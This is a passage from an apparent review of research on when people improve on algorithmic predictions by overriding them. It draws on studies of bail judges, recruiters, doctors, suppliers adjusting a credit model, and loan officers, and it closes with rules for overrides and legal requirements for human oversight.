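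Feedback helped most when reoffending was rare. In one dataset, the police rearrested 11 percent of people for a violent crime within two years. The researchers repeatedly told participants this figure, but those without feedback still predicted far too many arrests and were right only 60 percent of the time. Those with feedback were right 83 percent of the time in their last ten cases. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use, was right 89 percent of the time.

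Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89 percent of the time. So the participants may have learned mainly to predict fewer arrests, which is useful but different from learning which people are dangerous. In a dataset where 48 percent were rearrested, there was less to gain from predicting fewer arrests. Participants there were right 62 percent of the time without feedback and 64 percent with it, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

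Unlike the interviews about grades, the longer descriptions did not make people noticeably less accurate. Participants who saw only a few strong predictors ranked offenders about as well as the statistical models did. With the longer descriptions, how far the models outperformed participants depended on the dataset. In one that tracked rearrests, the half of offenders the researchers' model ranked riskiest included 66 percent of those the police rearrested, compared with 57 percent for the half participants ranked riskiest. This gap was much smaller than the one in the prison data described earlier. All these models were simple by current standards, so the results are better evidence of what people do with additional facts than of what AI can do with them.

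The difference between the grade interviews and these descriptions may be that Lin and colleagues kept irrelevant facts out of the descriptions. They suggest including some in future experiments.

Judges seldom get the kind of feedback that helped these participants, and because of selective labels, they can't get it for the people they jail. Lin and colleagues propose that courts ask judges to record their risk estimates and then tell them the results. The researchers expect this to correct a general tendency to overestimate risk, but doubt it would help judges as much in distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

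Feedback on outcomes would help least with the facts that make the best case for an override. A judge who sees hundreds of defendants without a fixed address could learn from feedback how much homelessness matters, but a model could learn the same thing if the court recorded homelessness. A fact as rare as the professor's broken leg may come up once in a judge's career, and she could learn very little from one outcome about whether she had weighed it correctly.

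## Do overrides help outside the bail court?

Overrides have helped in some occupations and done harm in others. Recruiters who often overruled a hiring test chose people who left their jobs sooner, and a car-parts retailer lost money when its merchants overrode a data-driven tool. But suppliers who could adjust a credit model's recommendations had fewer late payments. Whether doctors help patients by departing from one well-known treatment guideline depends on an unanswered medical question. The studies make different comparisons, and few of them can show that private information explains the results.

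### Recruiters and a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hire people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Recruiters, who had relied on CVs and interviews, now saw the rating as well. The firms encouraged them to consider it but let them hire whomever they preferred.

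The firms wanted workers who would stay, because half left within 99 days and the first several weeks were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers estimate its effect. They found that people hired with its help stayed about 25 percent longer, so the ratings contained useful information and at least some recruiters were using it.

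The researchers count an exception each time a recruiter hires someone ahead of an unsuccessful applicant with a better rating. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each colour. The yellow applicant got a job ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. If she had hired both yellows, she would have made six, the maximum, so her exception rate is 2/6, or a third. Dividing by the maximum adjusts for differences in recruiters' applicant pools and in the number of jobs they fill. The average rate was 22 percent, and the standard deviation across the 445 recruiters was 10 percentage points.

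A high exception rate could mean that a recruiter knows a lot or that she chooses badly. Hoffman and colleagues describe what she gains from hiring someone as

(1 − k)a + kb,

where a is the worker's value to the firm and b is anything else that influences her, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken belief about what makes a good employee. The weight k measures how far b distorts her choices. In this model, a recruiter makes more exceptions if she has better private information or if k is larger. But better information improves her hires, while a larger k makes them worse. The researchers could therefore learn which influence was stronger by checking whether recruiters who made more exceptions hired better or worse people.

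Recruiters who overruled the test more often hired worse people, at least by how long the workers stayed. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed about 6 percent less time. The test also helped less at locations where recruiters often overruled it. It lengthened employment by about 26 percent at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at a location one standard deviation above the average.

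Recruiters may have had reasons that the data don't show. The researchers could not see job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned her down would seem to have made an exception. If green applicants in her area had better jobs available, she might also have trouble keeping staff, through no fault of her own. The researchers controlled for local unemployment and the quality of the applicants. They also repeated the analysis using only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the results held.

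In a more direct check, the researchers took applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month, and compared them with the applicants chosen ahead of them. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellow, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When recruiters had chosen a red, the passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the red, and the passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. This check is somewhat unfair to the recruiters. If a recruiter passes over ten greens and later hires the best of them, the comparison includes only that person, not the other nine.

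Recruiters might also have been looking for people who would work fast rather than stay long. For about a quarter of hires, the researchers had a measure of output per hour, such as calls handled or tests graded. Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, and the estimates rule out all but a very small advantage.

The study gives good reason to think many exceptions were mistakes. But recruiters could have had useful information and still done poorly overall, like the noisy judge in the earlier example. Hoffman and colleagues caution that private information may be more valuable in skilled jobs or teamwork, where a short questionnaire is likely to miss more.

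### Doctors and a guideline for preventing strokes

Atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the heart's rhythm, can cause strokes. Without treatment, about 5 percent of patients have one each year. The blood thinner warfarin reduces the risk of stroke by about two thirds but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. To help doctors decide whom to treat, researchers developed the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. In 2006, professional guidelines began recommending treatment based on this score.

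In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) studied nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US veterans' health system. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score. Before that date, doctors treated about half of their patients, almost regardless of what the score would have been. Afterwards, doctors prescribed warfarin less often to patients with low scores, by 4.9 percentage points, and more often to those with high scores, by 1.6 points. But they still departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases, so ignorance of the guideline can't be the main reason they departed from it.

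To judge these departures, the researchers estimated how much each patient would benefit from warfarin. They used data from eight randomised trials and a machine-learning method for detecting differences in a treatment's effect between types of patient. The drug reduced the risk of stroke by about 3 percentage points for patients near the bottom of the range of estimated benefit and 6 points for those near the top. By this measure, doctors chose patients about as well as random selection would have. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would have prevented 14 percent more strokes per bleed caused.

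This calculation assumes that doctors knew nothing about a patient's likely benefit beyond the characteristics recorded in the trials, which is close to assuming that they had no useful private information. The researchers tried to test the assumption by adding facts that might have influenced doctors, such as a patient's risk of falling and his likelihood of taking his medicine. These facts explained very little of the doctors' choices, which is somewhat reassuring, but the test can't rule out influences missing from the records.

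Another weakness of the calculation was that the trials were too small to show which patients warfarin would cause to bleed. The researchers' conclusions changed substantially when they revised their work. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patients with the most to gain from warfarin tended to have a higher risk of bleeding to begin with. Veterans also had a higher risk of bleeding than the people in the trials, 5.0 percent against 2.7 percent.

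An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose warfarin would prevent six strokes per 100 patients in group A and three per 100 in group B. Without the drug, eight of every 100 patients in group A would have a serious bleed, compared with three in group B. If the drug causes three extra bleeds per 100 patients in both groups, doctors should treat group A first, because treatment prevents two strokes per extra bleed there and one in group B. But if the drug doubles everyone's risk of bleeding, it causes eight extra bleeds per 100 patients in group A and three in group B. Treatment then prevents 0.75 strokes per extra bleed in group A and still prevents one in group B, so doctors should treat group B first.

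CHADS2 does not include bleeding risk, so it would rank the first group first in either case. Abaluck and colleagues estimate that if the harm from warfarin is unrelated to its benefit, none of the doctors do better than the score. If the harm is proportional to a patient's existing risk of bleeding, more than 90 percent of them do, and following the guideline strictly could be worse than choosing patients at random. The trials did not establish which assumption is right, so the doctors' departures from the guideline could be widespread error or good judgment.

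The researchers also ranked patients by how likely doctors as a group were to treat them, a medical version of the predicted judge. They concluded that following this ranking might be better than following existing guidelines. But the ranking uses only recorded facts, so its success would not show that doctors had lasting private information. Doctors seem to have paid attention to signs of bleeding risk that were in the patient's record but not in the score, and a better guideline could include those signs.

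### Suppliers and a credit model

A supplier that delivers goods and lets the customer pay later is in effect making a loan. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 such lenders, which had nearly 500,000 borrowers in total. All the lenders subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network gives each borrower a credit score and recommends how much to lend. Most lenders needed this recommendation for their loan paperwork, and many limited how far their staff could depart from it.

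In November 2018, the researchers added a slider to the screens of about half of the lenders, chosen at random. It was initially set at the recommended amount, and lenders could move it up or down within a certain range. They were instructed to use it "to incorporate your expertise and private information". Moving the slider changed the official recommendation, so it also met the paperwork requirements. The other lenders saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

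Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model's recommendations by 18 percent more than lenders without it. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, moving credit towards borrowers with lower scores without lending more in total. Over the next two months, the share of credit that borrowers failed to repay on time fell by 13 percent more than it did for lenders without the slider, though it should have risen if the model had been right about these borrowers. Fewer debts also went to collection agencies. Scores from Experian, which did not use Credit2B's lending data, improved by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

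The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which little was public. Among listed companies and private companies with social media accounts, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. We would expect this if suppliers knew things about obscure customers that were not available to the model. Lenders were also more likely to have written comments about the borrowers whose credit they adjusted most. In one comment, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms". This is private information, but it may not help predict repayment, since a customer about to default might have made the same promise.

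Among borrowers with many competing lenders, the slider made repayment worse. But orders also grew by 68 percent more for lenders with the slider than for those without it. Lenders with the slider may have knowingly accepted slower payment from these borrowers to win their business, which would be an omitted payoff rather than a mistake. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they had only each lender's total orders, so they couldn't tell whether the extra business came from the borrowers whose payments got worse.

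Randomisation makes this better evidence than a comparison of lenders who chose to override with lenders who did not. But lenders could already depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more freedom with less. Two months is also a short time to judge a loan. Extra credit from a supplier may help a struggling customer pay this month's bill but make next year's harder to pay. The researchers could not see how lenders moved the slider, so they inferred it from the amounts lent. They also had not registered in advance which types of borrower they would compare, so the results for obscure companies are less secure than the overall result. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

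### Loan officers and algorithms

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending, in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit than loans approved by people and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but their performance fell as loans became riskier and more complicated, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady.

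People did worst on the difficult car loans, whereas suppliers did best with obscure borrowers. This may be because people don't necessarily have extra information about a complicated application. It may just contain more facts to weigh, and formulas have usually been better than people at that kind of task since Meehl's day. The car-lending experiment also compared people with an algorithm rather than testing what happens when people override one.

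Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied overrides more directly, at a small-business lender where loan officers make the final decision after an AI model makes a recommendation. Officers added more profit, compared with following the AI's recommendations, when they used more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a standard form, such as a borrower's explanation for a lawsuit. This fits the private-information argument well. But officers did not gather soft information at random. They might look for it mainly when they already suspect that the model is wrong, in which case whatever made them suspicious would explain some of the added profit.

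Encouraging people to question a model can also help even when they have no private information. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information-systems researcher at Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were urged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. An officer who looks harder at an application may remember information the AI lacks, or notice that the AI gave too much weight to a fact they both have. The result supports careful review in either case.

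### Merchants and growing products

Overrides can help in some cases even when they reduce profits overall. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. When merchants overrode the retailer's data-driven tool, they reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. Their overrides increased profitability for products in their growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining products.

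Private information could explain this difference. A growing product has a short sales history, so the tool has little data to learn from. A merchant, however, may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which a certain part wears out. For a mature product, years of sales data probably reflect most of what she knows.

However, a merchant who knew nothing about individual products could produce the same pattern by always being optimistic. Suppose three products each sold 100 units last year, and the tool forecasts the same for this year. The growing product sells 120, the mature one 100, and the declining one 80. If the merchant adds ten to every forecast, her errors are 10, 10, and 30, while the tool's are 20, 0, and 20. She beats the tool only on the growing product, and her total error is 50 against the tool's 40. To find out whether merchants had private information, an analyst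 would have to check whether, among the growing products, those whose forecasts they raised most also grew fastest.

People may also improve on a central recommendation only because it is crude. Columbia Business School describes a company that let its sales staff adjust list prices locally. Researchers estimated that the company could have earned up to 27 percent more than it did under this arrangement if it had used the information behind its list prices to set finer prices for each market. This is a hypothetical calculation, not a trial result. But if it is roughly right, much of what the staff contributed was detail that the company could have worked out from its own data.

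### What seems to make overrides work

Recruiters and bail judges both had facts that the models lacked, yet many of their overrides did harm. The suppliers' results suggest that people do better when they have such facts and the model has little other information. Chen and colleagues' finding about soft information also supports this explanation. Neither study randomly varied what people knew, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

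The suppliers also received unusually clear instructions. Credit2B told them by email, in a webinar and in on-screen messages to adjust the recommendation if they had information of their own about a customer. The firms in the hiring study only encouraged recruiters to consider the test. In the online forecasting experiments described earlier, Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced errors by steering people to base any departure from an algorithm only on their private information. The same instruction may have helped the suppliers, but they all received it with the slider, so nobody can separate the two effects.

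People have more to correct when a model is faulty or incomplete. The stroke guideline is the best example, if warfarin is more dangerous for people who already bleed easily. The call screener in Allegheny County who noticed that a score included an absent father had instead found an error in one family's data. Revising a guideline can fix an omission that affects everyone, but only someone familiar with the case is likely to notice an error like the screener's.

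The evidence that incentives matter is better, at least in lending. In the car-loan experiment, people fell furthest behind the algorithm at approval thresholds where their interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues also found that loan officers added less to profits where such conflicts were a problem. If a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on a default, it should lend only when the risk of default is below one in six. But an officer who earns a commission on every loan gains by approving one with a 30 percent risk, on which the lender can expect to lose $800. The commission can therefore lead her to make a bad override even if she has excellent private information about the borrower.

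Quick feedback is a more speculative explanation. Suppliers find out within weeks whether a customer has paid. The recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, and a doctor never learns which of her patients would have had a stroke without warfarin. This fits the results, but these occupations differ in many other ways, and none of the studies compared people who received feedback on their overrides with people who did not. In the hiring study, the benefit of the test seemed to grow over time, which may mean that recruiters learned to use it, but the later estimates come from only a few locations.

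It is also unclear whether limiting the size of adjustments helps. The suppliers could move the slider only within a range, which must have prevented some extreme mistakes. But every supplier with the slider had this limit, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have done worse without it. A limit does the most damage in a broken-leg case. If a supplier learns that a customer has closed its factory and stopped paying its staff, the right amount to lend is probably nothing. A slider that allows only a modest cut would keep the supplier from going that low, even though this is the best private information it is likely to have.

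## What should be done with information that only the decision-maker has?

People who defend overrides by appealing to private information face a dilemma. If a judge can say what she knows about a defendant and show that it predicts misconduct, the court can usually record it and include it in the score. If she can't say what it is, nobody can easily check whether it predicts misconduct. This argument is strong for most private information, but some facts are too rare for a model to learn from, and researchers can sometimes confirm that people know something they can't put into words.

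### Turning what a judge sees into data

A court can record a cue even if no judge can describe it. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to find out what judges respond to in a defendant's face. They trained a neural network to predict from the photograph alone whether a judge would jail the person.

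Judges jailed 23 percent of defendants overall. The quarter of defendants whose faces the network rated most likely to lead to jail went there 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated least likely. People charged with violent crimes went to jail only 4.8 points more often than other defendants. Depending on the measure, the face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the power to predict judges' decisions of a model that also used the charge and criminal record.

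Demographic facts and the impressions that psychologists usually study, such as trustworthiness and dominance, explained only about 22 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else influenced the predictions, the researchers generated pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible except in their predicted chance of being jailed by a judge. Participants guessed which face had the higher chance, learned from feedback until they were right nearly 70 percent of the time, and then described the difference. Many said that one face looked better groomed. The researchers then made new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants noticed that some faces were wider or puffier. In the real cases, judges were more likely to release defendants who were better groomed or had wider or puffier faces. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid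 society had not recognised these patterns.

The network learned what influences judges, which may not be what predicts misconduct. Among released defendants, police rearrested those with higher-rated faces more often, although some of that difference may come from officers reacting to the same faces. But the relationship was only about half as strong as needed to explain the judges' behaviour, assuming that judges respond to risk in a face as they do to risk in a record. The gap would close only if faces predicted rearrest nearly five times as strongly among jailed defendants as among released ones. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider this implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges were making mistakes. But their benchmark may be too strict. Rambachan found that many New York judges reacted too little to defendants' records. If judges in Mecklenburg County did the same, their stronger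 reaction to faces was not necessarily excessive.

A mug shot also leaves out the police narrative and whatever lawyers and relatives say at the hearing. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, suggest that courtroom transcripts and video might capture more of what judges use. In child protection, Grimon and Mills have already turned written notes into data by training a program to sort notes from about 11,000 reports into 131 topics. The topics were slightly better than chance at predicting whether a team had access to the risk score, at about 0.55 where 0.5 is guessing. This suggests that access changed the discussions, but the researchers did not use the topics to predict what would happen to a child.

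Recording more words doesn't guarantee better predictions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether interview transcripts help a language model predict the interviewees' decisions. The transcripts helped the model identify people's personality types but not predict their choices. A reader who did not know the answers found decision-related material about half the time, yet the model was right in about 40 percent of cases whether or not it was present. Longer transcripts and follow-up questions did not help either. The paper recommends asking people what they did in specific past situations instead of inviting them to describe themselves. A court that followed this advice might ask a defendant how he got to his last hearing rather than whether he is reliable.

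### Facts that stay out of the model

A model can't learn much about a fact that applies to one defendant in 5,000. A court that decides 10,000 cases a year will see it about twice a year, and some of those defendants will be jailed, so no one will learn whether they would have missed court. Meehl argued that a person understands what a broken leg implies without examples. A language model may now be able to make the same inference, because it is trained on general text as well as case records, so rarity is a weaker objection to relying on a model than it was in the 1950s. But someone still has to notice the fact and enter it, and developers would have few cases to check the model's answer against.

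Some facts may also be better left to the judge because recording them takes time. If a clerk needs ten minutes to read each file and code a dozen details, 10,000 cases take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. That time may be worth spending to record homelessness, which affects many defendants. It is harder to justify for a detail that changes three decisions a year, especially if the judge reads the file anyway.

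Legal limits favour override only when the law lets a person use a fact but keeps it out of a model. For example, a court might let a judge read a confidential medical report but forbid anyone to copy it into a database. Often a ban applies to both the person and the model. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. A model that doesn't know defendants' race must treat every arrest as equally informative, while one that does could learn to give less weight to arrests of minority residents. Discrimination law may prohibit this correction, and a judge who made it herself could face the same objection.

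Some facts predict behaviour only as long as no decision depends on them. If having a job improved a defendant's score, more defendants would ask a friend to say he employed them. But defendants also try to impress judges, and lawyers tell them to comb their hair and wear a suit. Courts therefore have to verify such facts whether a judge or an algorithm uses them. The risk of manipulation supports letting judges override the algorithm only if they are better than clerks at recognising false claims.

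Judges have a better reason to override a score when they learn something after it was calculated. If a defendant's sister offers him a room ten minutes before the hearing, a score calculated that morning can't reflect it. But if the news concerns one of the model's inputs, such as an old conviction that turns out to belong to someone else, the court should recalculate the score, because the judge would otherwise have to guess how much it should change.

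Knowledge that people can't state is harder to defend, but analysts can sometimes confirm that it exists, as Alur and colleagues did with emergency doctors. Their result describes the doctors as a group, however, so an individual doctor can't use it to judge whether her unease about a patient is justified.

### Trusting one's own judgment against a better record

A decision-maker with sincere reasons for an override must still decide how far to trust them. In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, Bishop and Trout (2002) urge philosophers of science to take the record of statistical prediction rules seriously. They oppose selective defection, which means generally following a successful rule but abandoning it whenever a case looks like an exception.

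The argument against overriding a score selectively is about policies rather than single decisions. A judge will decide hundreds of cases, so the question is whether overriding the score whenever she feels sure works better than always following it. In the studies that Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed, it worked worse. An override still looks better to her in each case because she is comparing the score alone with the score plus everything else she knows.

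Weak judges may feel just as sure as good ones that they are better than most. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, interviewers who received random answers felt as well informed as those who received honest ones. Suppose that one judge in ten lowers the misconduct rate by 1 percentage point through her overrides, that the other nine each raise it by 3, and that all ten are equally confident. A judge who knows only that she is confident should expect her overrides to raise the rate by 2.6 points.

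The main objection to this argument is that decision-makers sometimes do have a real "broken leg", a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. Suppose a screener in Allegheny County knows that the father who accounts for a high score is in jail. Even if other screeners' overrides often fail, she shouldn't ignore this fact. Most of those overrides were based on weaker reasons, such as impressions of a caller's motives, so their failures are little evidence against an override based on an absence that the jail can confirm. The general evidence against overrides applies to her only if her reason is similar to the ones other screeners had.

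She can check whether her reason is as clear-cut as Meehl's broken leg, without relying on her own confidence. For instance, she can write down the fact without her impressions and ask whether a colleague who had never met the family would reach the same conclusion. "The father is in jail" passes this test, but "the mother seemed evasive" probably doesn't.

Requiring screeners to give reasons for overrides still leaves room for judgment, because someone has to decide which reasons are strong enough, and people tend to treat too many cases as exceptions. But reviewers can examine reasons more easily than they can compare screeners' feelings of certainty. They can see, for example, that a screener gave "in jail" as a reason twice last year and "seemed evasive" 40 times.

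### Rules for overriding

Many organisations could start by requiring written reasons, but a weak requirement accomplishes little. In Kentucky, as described earlier, a judge could satisfy it by saying "flight risk" over the telephone. Reviewers may also accept empty reasons. Ludwig and Mullainathan recall a psychology experiment in which people waiting to use a photocopier were more likely to let a stranger go first if she gave a reason. Saying that she needed to make copies worked as well as giving a real reason. A better form would ask the judge to name a specific fact, say how she knows it, and confirm that the score doesn't already use it. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people predicted better when they could see an algorithm's inputs, which supports asking whether the score already uses the fact, although nobody in that experiment had to write reasons.

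A supervisor can check a stated fact by calling the jail or the employer, but she can't check the decision-maker's impression of a person she has never seen. Evidence from Allegheny County suggests that requiring a supervisor's approval doesn't prevent all useful overrides. A fault caused the county's screening tool to show some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it needed that approval. The study did not compare offices with and without the requirement, so it can't show whether approval improves overrides.

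Any rule that makes overrides harder may discourage good ones along with bad ones. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse a decision-maker who pays an extra price for mistakes that go against a recommendation, perhaps because they lead to an audit. Add this price, *d*, to the earlier formula for a judge's threshold, in which *a* is the harm of a needless detention and *b* the harm of misconduct. If the algorithm recommended detaining a man, she will now detain him when

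m > a / (a + b + d).

If *a*, *b* and *d* are equal, her threshold falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. If private information then lowers her estimate of a defendant's risk to 40 percent, she will still jail him. Albright found the reverse in Kentucky, where a recommendation of leniency seemed to make release safer for judges.

Feedback on past overrides would burden judges less, but it can't cover the people they jail. Courts could also ask judges to record their risk estimates, as Lin and colleagues propose. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite sentencing judges in Essex County, New Jersey, who recorded predictions for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. Those predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with reoffending, measured 20 years later. Bail judges could learn from their predictions much sooner because most cases end within a few months, but they may mainly learn to expect less misconduct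 overall.

A proven record takes a long time to build, so it is hard to give discretion only to people who have one, though the idea sounds attractive, especially if a tenth of judges really do improve on the score. A typical judge in the mid-Atlantic study had about 600 cases and released about 500 people. At a misconduct rate of 15 percent, chance alone gives her measured rate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than many real differences between judges. To reduce the error to half a point, she would have to release about 5,100 people, which would take roughly 35 years at the study's pace.

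A court could build up evidence faster by grouping all its judges' overrides by reason. If 60 judges each release five people in a year against a recommendation because a relative has confirmed an offer of housing, the court will have 300 outcomes to compare with those of similar people who had no such offer. If a housing offer predicts outcomes well and is common enough to record, the court can add it to the score, and judges will no longer need to override for it.

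### Advice designed around what people know

Developers normally design recommendations to be right as often as possible if everyone follows them, which may be a poor design for people with private information. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested alternatives in an online hiring game. Its 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants and could win a bonus for choosing correctly. They knew whether an applicant wanted to work in engineering, sales or communications, but the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E.

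All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60 percent of sales applicants and 40 percent of communications applicants. Someone who knew only the job, or only the personality type, could make the right choice for 76 percent of applicants. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive no advice or one of four kinds. The table shows what each algorithm recommended for each type and how often participants made the right choice.

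| Advice | A | B and C | D | E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Triage | Reject | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | – | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm gave the advice that would be most accurate if people always followed it. The complementary algorithm ignored engineering applicants, because participants already knew to hire them, and gave the best advice about everyone else. The triage algorithms gave no advice about types B and C, where participants' knowledge of the job was more useful.

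Type E shows why the complementary advice worked better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten applicants are type E. Four want engineering jobs and are all good, while only two of the other six are good. The predictive algorithm recommends hiring type E because six of the ten are good, so a participant who follows it hires all ten and is right about six. The complementary algorithm recommends rejecting type E. A participant who overrides it only for the engineering applicants hires four, rejects six, and is right about eight.

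However, someone who followed the complementary advice blindly would reject all ten and be right about only four. The design depends on people overriding the advice in the right cases. Participants often did, but they still fell far short of the 96 percent accuracy that ideal use of the complementary triage advice would have given them. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clearer among the rest.

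A court would find such advice harder to design. McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly how jobs, personality types and ability were related, and participants could consult a chart of the whole applicant pool. A court that knew how judges' private facts relate to misconduct could often add those facts to the score instead. The method is therefore most promising where an organisation can study such facts in a sample of past cases but can't afford to record them in every new case.

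Withholding some recommendations requires less knowledge of what the judge sees. In the 2022 model, McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding a recommendation when the algorithm is uncertain can improve decisions, because the judge then doesn't have to fear contradicting one. She can also infer that the case is close, but she loses whatever information the algorithm had.

An algorithm can also point out important facts without recommending a decision. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers a designer who doesn't know what private information the user has. For someone who uses all information correctly, private facts can only reduce the expected loss. The worst case for the designer is therefore a user with no private information, so the best highlighting policy for that user also gives the best guarantee for everyone else. The proof doesn't apply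 to a judge who responds to noise in what she sees, because extra information can make her decisions worse.

### What oversight laws assume

Laws that require human oversight often assume that people can recognise a mistaken prediction. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but it contains no similar warning about overriding a system too often, the mistake most judges in the mid-Atlantic study seem to have made.

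In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency could adopt it.

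The staff in Allegheny County who resisted incorrect scores did some of what Green doubts people can do. The suppliers that Costello and colleagues studied also made better use of a model when they had more freedom to adjust it. But these results can't show that a judge with five minutes per defendant would do equally well, so they support Green's demand for evidence about each kind of oversight.

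Removing human discretion wouldn't fix bad models either. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that many algorithms in criminal justice perform poorly because developers built them badly, and that nobody has to test them the way manufacturers must test new medicines. Yet even a well-designed tool doesn't guarantee fair decisions if judges can depart from it. In 2019, New York City adopted a new bail tool that a research centre connected with both researchers had helped to build. The tool recommended release for 83.9 percent of Black defendants and 83.5 percent of white defendants, but judges released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher. We can't tell the judges' reasons from this difference, but they clearly did more than add neutral facts about risk.

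### Reasons for human control that do not depend on prediction

A person may deserve a human decision-maker even if a model predicts his behaviour better, because his right to be heard doesn't depend on whether hearings make predictions more accurate. A defendant may want to explain that an arrest on his record was a case of mistaken identity, or to ask why the court considers him dangerous. Ludwig and Mullainathan link these concerns to the American constitutional rights to confront one's accuser and to due process, and argue that "it's a complicated black box" is not an acceptable explanation for jailing someone.

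Accountability is a separate argument for allowing overrides. If a judge wrongly jails someone, she can explain her decision, a higher court can reverse it, and in some places voters can remove her. A model can't answer for a decision in this way. But judges can be accountable without unlimited power to override, as they already are when they apply sentencing rules they did not write. Someone could also remain responsible for choosing the model, setting its threshold and correcting its errors. Green worries that agencies will instead blame the front-line worker who followed the model.

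The right to be heard can count against the use of private information. A defendant can't contest a judge's unstated impression of his face, just as he can't contest a secret formula. But if she says he has nowhere to live, he can produce a lease. The right therefore supports having a human judge who listens, states her reasons and corrects mistakes. It doesn't justify jailing someone because of a feeling she can't explain.
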